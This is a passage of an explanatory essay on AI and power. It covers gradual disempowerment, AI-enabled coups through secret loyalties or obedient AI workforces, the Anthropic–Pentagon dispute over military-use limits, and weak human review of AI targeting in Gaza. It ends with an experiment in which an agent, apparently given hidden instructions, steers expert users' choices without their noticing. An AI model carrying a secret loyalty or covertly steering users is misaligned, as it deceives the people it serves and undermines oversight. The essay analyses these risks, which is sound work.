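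The economy, the state and culture could also push one another along. Suppose that wages shrink as a share of national income:

- Governments then collect less of their revenue from workers and more from companies that run AI, so ministers listen more closely to those companies and make it easier to automate the next industry.
- The same companies have more money to spend on media. AI produces more of what people read and watch, and it becomes ordinary to think that machines make better decisions than officials or neighbours do.
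- People who think so put up less resistance when a ministry or an employer replaces its staff, and wages fall further.

The loop could matter even if each link is fairly weak, because every turn makes the next one easier. It is also hard to reverse, since people would need political influence to regain economic influence, and vice versa. Oil states are a partial precedent. Many political scientists argue that governments funded by oil have less need to bargain with taxpayers and are less accountable to them. Norway, the usual exception, was already a stable democracy when it struck oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the dependence on taxpayers that helped to create them.

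*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects instead that Kulveit and colleagues, like Atoosa Kasirzadeh in a similar scenario, assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption does need a defence, because AI companies depend on paying customers, functioning power grids and governments that tolerate them, and mass unemployment would threaten all three. Angry voters might also stop the process while they still can.

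Kulveit and colleagues can answer part of this. If existing trends are enough to cause the loss of influence, an interruption might delay it without preventing it. A crisis could even speed it up, because a government short of money has a strong reason to replace its staff with AI. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that gradual disempowerment is inevitable more than the claim that it is a serious risk.

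A harder objection is that people often keep power without being needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. If citizens keep the vote and own shares in the companies that run AI, they might be just as hard to ignore. The best reply is that pensioners live among workers who pay for, staff and defend the state, and who expect to retire one day themselves. There is no known example of a democracy in which almost everyone lives like a pensioner, so we can't tell from today's pensioners whether votes and shares would give citizens enough influence once their work was no longer needed.

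*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) outlines a more material version of the scenario, in which people lose their jobs and eventually can't afford basic necessities. It proposes managing how society integrates AI and making sure people's needs are met. Income support would address the poverty, but it would not restore people's lost influence, because the state would not need the people it supports.

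Narayanan and Kapoor accept some of this worry. They rank inequality, the concentration of power and the erosion of democracy above catastrophic misalignment as risks of normal technology. They call such risks extremely serious but doubt that they threaten humanity's existence.

### Control by a very small group

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) also starts from the fact that rulers need other people, but it focuses on someone who deliberately exploits the change. Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and civil servants, a coup would not depend on their cooperation.

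A simple calculation gives a sense of how much the number of people matters. Suppose that a plot needs the cooperation of *n* people and that each of them independently refuses with probability *q*. The chance that nobody refuses is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each person has a 5% chance of stopping a plot (*q* = 5%), a plot that needs 100 people has a 0.6% chance of getting past all of them. With 10 people the chance is 60%, and with 3 it is 86%. Real people don't decide independently, since both courage and fear spread, and few plots fail because of one refusal. But if 97 of the 100 people are replaced by copies of one AI model with the same instructions, the copies will probably all obey or all refuse, so they don't provide 97 independent checks.

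In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could build an AI workforce that is openly loyal to them rather than to the law or the constitution. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve everyone while working for one person. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Davidson and colleagues name the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters, and they think a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

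Alignment doesn't stop people from using AI to seize power and may make it easier, because plotters want a perfectly obedient AI. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that such a coup also risks a takeover by the AI itself, because the plotters have to trust it with power and can't easily use other people to keep it in check at the same time. If the AI is misaligned, the plotters could lose too.

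Exclusive access is the easiest part to attack. If freely available models are only a few months behind the best, as Kapoor and Narayanan say, no group can keep a decisive advantage for long. But a coup may need an advantage for only a few days, and laboratories use models internally before they release them. The argument about a loyal workforce doesn't depend on exclusive access. A president who already commands the army needs AI that obeys, and having the same model would do little to protect the opposition.

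Another objection is that all this requires AI that surpasses top human experts in several fields, and an army or ministry willing to hand its work over to that AI. Slow deployment would give colleagues, courts and legislators years to notice what was happening. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their essay, so its evidence doesn't cover the military, the institution that matters most in a coup.

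Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects audit their systems for secret loyalties, enforce rules against misuse and share frontier systems with several independent parties. They also propose that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. These measures are in tension with some plans to slow AI development, because a single national project would be easier to slow than half a dozen competing companies but also easier for one person to take over. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly warn that central control over AI increases the concentration of power.

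### A government that replaces its officials

Imagine a country that replaces 180,000 of its 200,000 officials with AI. The systems assess taxes, pay benefits, issue permits and draft regulations, and the remaining 20,000 people supervise them.

If AI is normal technology, this should take decades. Departments would automate routine letters long before they automated decisions about who loses a benefit, and those that moved too fast would make visible mistakes that courts, auditors and voters would force them to correct. The 20,000 would do real work, because their job would now be to specify and check what AI does. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, likewise doubt that even artificial general intelligence (AI at a broadly human level) would bring a "truly post-human bureaucracy." It would count against Narayanan and Kapoor if the government finished automating in three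 years, including the decisions that matter most, and if serious errors persisted without anyone bringing the staff back.

Kulveit and colleagues would worry even if AI replaced human caseworkers slowly and competently. Benefits might arrive faster, but the government would no longer depend on a large workforce that could strike, leak or explain to a minister why a rule was cruel, and each year it would find it a little easier to ignore the public. The theory would look wrong if voters demanded human caseworkers and got them, against the wishes of the finance ministry and the AI suppliers, and if the public kept winning such changes as automation spread. One election would not settle the question, because defenders of a gradual theory can always say that the decline has yet to come. They should therefore name in advance a level of automation at which public influence ought to have fallen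 measurably.

Davidson and colleagues would ask who can change the systems' instructions. If the head of government can, no human official would have the chance to refuse an order to freeze the opposition's bank accounts or lose its ballot papers. A decade without a coup would prove little, because coups are rare in stable democracies. Unannounced tests would be more informative. Auditors could send the systems unlawful orders that appear to come from the head of government and see whether models from different suppliers refuse. If the models refused reliably, and nobody could retrain them alone or in secret, they might be a better barrier to a coup than human officials, whom a plotter can frighten or bribe.

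A legislature could also demand a vote before the officials leave. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that the US executive branch should need approval from Congress before it deploys AI in certain high-risk roles. It argues that legislators can't foresee every design choice and write a rule for it, but that relying on the executive's good faith would be equally unwise. Congress could still easily refuse at that stage, because the officials would still be in their jobs. The approval requirement would have to cover later changes as well, or the government could win approval for one model and replace it with a more obedient one the following year.

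## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use

Congress does not have to approve each AI model the US military uses, and some limits on these models have come from suppliers' contracts instead. In 2026, Anthropic refused to remove two contract limits that barred the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human control. The government ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military.

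### From a contract clause to a ban

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare." The same limits had applied while the Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work.

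In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable." He then gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the military exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to meet defence needs.

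Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the military and others that relied on it. About an hour later, Hegseth forbade every company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The formal notice that reached Anthropic on 4 March was much narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) pointed out that it affected contractors only when they used Claude directly in their military contracts.

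That same morning, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. Two days earlier, Michael had written the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

### What "all lawful uses" would have allowed

The "all lawful uses" clause would have mattered most where the law is permissive. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives the example of detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which the government can buy without a warrant. A single record reveals little, but AI could combine millions of them into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for this kind of mass surveillance, while the clause would have allowed it wherever the law did not forbid it.

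The word "lawful" places even less of an outside limit on weapons. Congress has passed laws on the use of force in general, but *All Lawful Use*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, found that only Pentagon policy specifically regulates autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wrote that policy and can change it, so a promise to use Claude only in lawful autonomous weapons would have been largely a promise to follow the Pentagon's own rules.

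Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons applied only to fully autonomous ones, which Amodei defines as those that select and attack targets with no human involvement. He supports partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. His definition would not have covered software that proposes targets for a person to approve, as Israel's did in Gaza, even if the person barely checked them.

### Who should decide

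Anthropic had different reasons for its two limits. Amodei argued that today's models are not reliable enough to control weapons on their own and would put both soldiers and civilians at risk. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and wrote that they might one day be critical to national defence. He offered to help make the models more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. His argument about surveillance was mainly political. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and said that it is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI.

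The government's main argument was that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military uses its tools within the law. Voters can't remove the head of Anthropic as they can a president. Hegseth told the company that its competitors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) adds that a critical supplier makes operations uncertain when it reserves control over lawful uses.

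Michael had two incidents to support this concern. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. In the other incident, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. According to media reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), this was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and the court record contains no evidence that the company tried to stop it.

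The government is right that a company shouldn't approve military operations one at a time. But Anthropic's limits were general rules that the Pentagon could read before buying, more like a truck's load limit than a veto. Anthropic weakened this defence by offering to grant exceptions by phone. It presumably meant the offer as a concession, but the offer would have given the company a say in individual operations.

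The democratic argument is also stronger against the surveillance limit than against the weapons limit. A developer has unusually good evidence about whether its model can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, which is a technical question, but Anthropic has no special authority on the political question of whether the state may buy its citizens' location records. Still, a company doesn't need special authority to decline a sale. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the change. It is harder to explain why the government did more than choose another supplier.

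### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon formally excluded Anthropic under two laws, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains on the law firm blog Wiley Connect. On 9 March, Anthropic challenged the use of each law in a different court.

| | Section 3252 of the armed forces code | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
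| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system | "Manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government by 2–1, 25 September |
| Result | The court set the designation aside | The exclusion stands |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found that it had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand and that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk. Her ruling covered the orders Trump and Hegseth had posted online as well as the formal designation. It left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by ordinary means.

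Lin gave particular weight to how the government's explanation had changed. In a statement to the court on 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or switch it off during a military operation. But once Anthropic has delivered a model, it can't access, change or shut down the military's copy. A week later, Michael wrote only about the danger that a future version might contain hidden changes. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands, and was left arguing that it couldn't trust the company.

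The judges in Washington had already been more sympathetic to the military, refusing in April to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a limited financial loss for one company against having courts manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. In September, two of the three judges held that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. On this reading, Anthropic can "manipulate" Claude even with the best intentions, because it trains its values into each new version and the military can't keep using an old one forever.

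This reading is broad, because every AI developer shapes its models through training. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, argued that the law was meant for deliberate subversion, not for a supplier that openly enforces its terms. Her argument is stronger on this point, because sabotage depends on the buyer not knowing about it, and Anthropic had put its limits in the contract.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable," and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box." They treated this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude, but it is just as good a reason to keep such models out of autonomous weapons, as Anthropic originally argued.

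The two courts also disagreed about motive. The majority in Washington found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI. The ultimatum supports this, because Hegseth tied the threat to the contract two days before Amodei published his refusal. Michael's memo supports Lin's view, because it lists the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons it had become a greater risk. The government probably had both motives. A contract dispute could explain why it stopped using Claude, but hardly why Hegseth told military contractors to end even their unrelated business with Anthropic.

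### Where the dispute stands

The conflicting rulings caused some confusion. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* quotes Michael as insisting after Lin's decision that the label still applied. The judges in Washington said they had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower law, but that it did not control their decision under the 2018 law. The president had called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs," but four days after the Washington ruling, the company signed the White House Accord with him.

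On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The exclusion remains in force unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it.

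The Pentagon has meanwhile been moving its work away from Anthropic. Michael said in June that the move was about two-thirds complete, MeriTalk reported. By 10 September, the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the rest would soon follow. If Anthropic eventually wins, it may recover its reputation and its business with contractors, but no court has ordered the Pentagon to buy from it again.

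### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but says it kept three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. To enforce them, it relies mainly on controlling how the models run. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a cloud-only service that uses the company's own safety filters and involves some of its staff. The company does not install models on devices that the military could use as weapons. OpenAI also told the government that it opposed the label on Anthropic.

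The companies' own accounts make the Pentagon's choice look odd. The government said it feared that a supplier could interfere with a model in use. Anthropic couldn't see or block the military's requests to Claude, whereas OpenAI runs the filters and can update them, so it has more practical power to interfere. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Anthropic insisted on a formal limit it couldn't enforce, while OpenAI gave the Pentagon broader formal rights and kept some real control. The Pentagon apparently cared more about the formal right to decide than about who had real control.

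OpenAI's controls may not be enough. A filter can recognise a request to build a surveillance system more easily than it can recognise surveillance split into a million small requests, each about one harmless record. Keeping the service in the cloud doesn't physically prevent autonomous attacks, since a drone with a data link could take instructions from a distant computer. After the agreement drew wide criticism, Altman announced extra terms that he said would stop domestic spying and keep the models from military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. The Intercept (2026) reported that the company's shifting explanations had only raised more questions.

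OpenAI also says its contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so that the government can't loosen the limits by changing a policy. In *Perfectly Transparent*, the blogger drew337494 quotes this assurance but is unsure how much protection it gives. For weapons, its value depends on how strict today's policy is.

### The rules that apply when a supplier sets no limit

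Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not ban autonomous weapons, which it defines as those that can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Senior officials must approve many of them before development and again before use, although some are exempt, including certain human-supervised defences against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

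Much depends on the word "appropriate," which the directive does not define. US officials have explained that a person can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. A commander who releases armed drones over a marked area for an hour might therefore comply without seeing any of the targets. That may be reasonable over an empty stretch of sea, where any large metal object is probably a warship, but it would be reckless over a town.

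The directive binds the Pentagon and the armed forces, but not the CIA, other countries or the companies that supply the models. A defense secretary can rewrite it without Congress's approval. The general laws of war still apply. They forbid deliberate attacks on civilians and attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, but they don't specify how much of a targeting decision a person must make.

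In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty. It created no inspections or penalties and did not commit Russia or any other nuclear power. It was still useful, because neither government could later give AI the launch decision without openly breaking its word or hiding what it had done.

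The statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. A president who has ten minutes to decide whether an attack is real must rely on what the warning system reports. If AI interprets the radar data and drafts the options, a human still makes the decision, but nobody has time to check the evidence.

Broader international rules may follow. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text. The governments left open whether it will be legally binding, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The decision does not yet restrict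 any weapon, and even a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it.

European law doesn't fill this gap either. Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act excludes defence entirely.

### How well a supplier's refusal protects people

A developer's limits on the use of its models can take effect much sooner than a treaty, and they can draw on its knowledge of how those models fail. But Anthropic's limits depended on the Pentagon's honesty, because the company couldn't see how the military used Claude. The limits may have prevented some misuse, but there is no public evidence that they did.

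The limits also applied only to Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon replaced most of those within about six months. If five companies could supply a suitable model and each independently had an 80% chance of refusing a dangerous use, all five would refuse only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). The military needs just one willing supplier, so the least cautious company largely determines how much protection such limits provide.

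Punishing one company for refusing also makes the others less likely to refuse. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than its $200 million agreement was worth. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the technology industry association CCIA also raised concerns about the uncertainty for other contractors.

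Anthropic's refusal still showed the public what the Pentagon wanted permission to do, and the resulting criticism pushed OpenAI to announce stricter terms. If Anthropic had quietly accepted the clause, outsiders might not have learned that the limits were gone.

The two limits need different replacements. Testing could settle much of the argument about weapons. The Pentagon already evaluates each new Claude model before using it, so a contract could bar a model from autonomous weapons until independent testers found that, under realistic conditions, it misidentified targets no more often than trained crews do. Testing can't settle how much the state should know about its citizens, but Congress could decide that by requiring a warrant for bulk purchases of Americans' data. The law would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model.

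## Whether human approval works as a safeguard: targeting in Gaza and experiments on reviewers

Both the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons and Anthropic's contract limit allowed software that proposes targets for a person to approve. The best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli military system that reportedly marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) described the system on 3 April 2024 in +972 Magazine, after an investigation by the magazine and its sister publication Local Call. Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians for every junior Hamas* (2024) says Abraham's sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

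The officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected members, including junior ones, of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. By their account, which the Israeli news site Ynetnews repeats, the army approved Lavender for extensive use after an intelligence unit checked a random sample of its results and concluded that it was right 90% of the time.

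Officers could adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking why it had picked someone or looking at the underlying intelligence. One source quoted by Longreads (2024) called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said each target usually got about "20 seconds," enough to check that the person was male. A mistake could kill many people besides the one Lavender had marked. The Conversation describes a companion system called Where's Daddy? that alerted the military when a marked person came home, often to their family. The officers also said the army would accept the deaths of 15 to 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant.

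### What the Israeli military says

The IDF, Israel's military, told the Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

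The two accounts of procedure may both be true, because the military described its directives and the officers described what they saw people do. An officer can spend 20 seconds on a target even when the rules require an independent examination. The accounts do conflict about the software itself. The officers said Lavender identified suspected militants, but the military says none of its AI does this. However, Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. A few days after the investigation appeared, UPI (2024) reported that a military spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, had defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.

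Both sides therefore agree that a database combined intelligence about suspected militants and that analysts used such tools when they identified targets. The figures of 37,000 people, a 10% error rate and 20 seconds all come from testimony. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them. But it finds that the evidence suggests the tool was used more for speed than for accuracy.

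Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* that early accounts of people having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect. Citing a 2024 investigation by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, they write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the confidence levels human commanders were willing to accept, that is, Israel's rules of engagement.

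This correction matters, but it is a weak defence. If it is right, the most important human decision came before any officer looked at a name. Whoever accepted a system that was wrong about one person in ten had in effect accepted thousands of errors, and the officers who approved individual targets could reduce that number only by catching errors in review.

### The arithmetic of approval

Suppose a system makes *N* recommendations, a share *p* of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches a share *r* of the wrong ones. The number of errors that get through is

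*N* × *p* × (1 − *r*)

With the reported figures, *N* is 37,000 and *p* is 0.1, so Lavender would have wrongly marked 3,700 people. A reviewer who catches 10% of these errors would let 3,330 through, and one who catches 90% would let 370 through. If both approve every correct recommendation, about 9% of the first reviewer's approvals are wrong, compared with about 1% of the second's. A person has approved every target on both lists, but the first reviewer has barely reduced the software's 10% error rate.

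These are numbers of approvals rather than deaths, because nobody has published how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked. The 10% figure is also uncertain, because the unit that measured it had to decide who counted as a militant, and a looser definition would make the same list look more accurate.

The value of *r* depends on what the reviewer checks as well as how hard they concentrate. An officer who only confirms that a target is male can catch an error only when the marked person is a woman. If women made up 5% of the people Lavender marked wrongly, a perfect check would give an *r* of 0.05, and spending longer on it would not raise *r*.

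A proper check would have taken much longer, but it was possible. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 approvals take about 206 hours. At half an hour each, they take 18,500 hours, or about 46 eight-hour days for a team of 50 analysts. An army can staff a team that size, but this one apparently felt it couldn't wait 46 days. One intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews said that "they were always pressuring us" to provide more targets.

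Other armies face the same temptation. Kahn and her co-authors report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, needed 20 people to match the performance of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. A staff one-hundredth the size has far fewer people who might notice a mistake, though the software may free them to do more checking. These reports don't show that American officers approve targets carelessly.

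In the formula, a more accurate system lets fewer errors through if *r* stays the same, but *r* may fall as the system improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people miss more of a system's errors when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose engineers halve Lavender's error rate from 10% to 5%, and the reviewers, now more trusting, catch 20% of errors instead of 60%. Either way, 1,480 errors get through. The drop in *r* is invented and may well be larger than a real one, but it shows how reviewers can cancel out an improvement without anyone noticing.

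### Trusting machines too much and too little

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. It produces errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where they follow its bad advice. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject advice they should have taken.

People have died both because operators trusted automated systems too much and because they trusted them too little. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. The causes included a failure in the systems that track aircraft and tell friend from foe, and an established practice of relying on the automated settings. In 1988, the combat system of the US warship *Vincennes* correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification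 and shot the aircraft down, killing all 290 people on board. A safeguard that only made reviewers more suspicious of machines would therefore prevent some disasters and cause others.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) was an early attempt to measure both tendencies in a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these ten rounds, after giving an answer, they got advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

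Participants changed their answer 23% of the time. Among those who received AI advice, the rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people trust AI more than either ignorance or expertise does. People gave the most weight to a human analyst when told the adviser had been extensively tested, but preferred the AI when told testing was still under way.

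The average participant got 53% of the practice rounds right, when guessing would have got 50%. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to take advice from anyone who claims to be better at it, so these switches are better evidence of who listens to AI than of who listens too much.

### Future officers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the original sample who were of similar age and had been to university. In the paper's main comparison, the cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time and the civilians 11.6%. The rates in its summary statistics are higher, at 14% and 23%, but the cadets' rate is still the lower one. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, the civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9% of trials.

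More encouragingly, the cadets switched almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been thoroughly tested, and whether the adviser was a person or a machine made no significant difference to them. That is roughly how one would want an officer to treat a targeting system. The civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers.

The researchers think training may explain the difference, though they acknowledge that they can't prove it. Another, simpler explanation is that the cadets had better reason to stick to their first answer, because they got 77% of their practice rounds right and the civilians got 52%. Switching less also isn't always better, since the advice was correct in half of the advice conditions. And the cadets were answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, under none of the pressure that the intelligence officers in Israel described.

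### Doctors with a faulty adviser

Medicine offers evidence from people doing their own job. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. For each image, they had to choose a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, the researchers made 12 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the results:

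| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. If reviewers of Lavender's list caught errors at the rates in the last column, about 2,000 to 3,000 of the 3,700 errors would get through. Judging a mammogram is a different task from judging whether someone is a militant, and radiologists at least look at the evidence themselves.

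As the review points out, the AI was simulated, so the study measures how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how any real product performs. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also high. The comparison is between good and bad advice, rather than with no advice, so some of the gap may come from good suggestions that helped.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a newer and much smaller study, does include readings without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery), the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it didn't change. With only 30 ratings per group and condition, the study is too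 small to show that experts are immune, and the mammogram results suggest they aren't. But it supports the view that people who can do the task well alone are harder to mislead.

The staff who most need an AI's advice are the least able to tell when it is wrong. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that AI will let less skilled staff do skilled work and calls the arrangement "human review."

Language models add fluent explanations, which might make bad advice more persuasive. In a 2025 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with at least 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors were free to ignore the advice, but they scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others. The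 trial suggests that general training in AI is not enough protection, though it was small and its written cases left out the patient, who might say something that doesn't fit the diagnosis.

### Experts who followed a coin flip

All of these experiments have a correct answer, but many decisions that matter for the direction of AI research don't. The best evidence on such decisions comes from a 2026 trial at Anthropic by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* asked 50 professionals in causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from coincidences, to advise a fictional farming cooperative. Working with Claude Code, each had to estimate how much a subsidised advice service raised farms' productivity and then recommend either extending it to all farms or ending it.

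Along the way, the participants had to make four analytical decisions, such as how to measure productivity, where both options were defensible. A coin flip determined which option each participant's agent would favour on each of these and on the final recommendation. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. The participants didn't know that it had been told to take a side.

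They chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical decisions. Chance would give 50%. One way to read the number is to suppose that the agent settles a share *d* of the decisions outright and people split evenly on the rest. Then

*d* + (1 − *d*)/2 = 0.86

which makes *d* 0.72. It is as if the coin decided 72% of the questions and the experts decided 28%.

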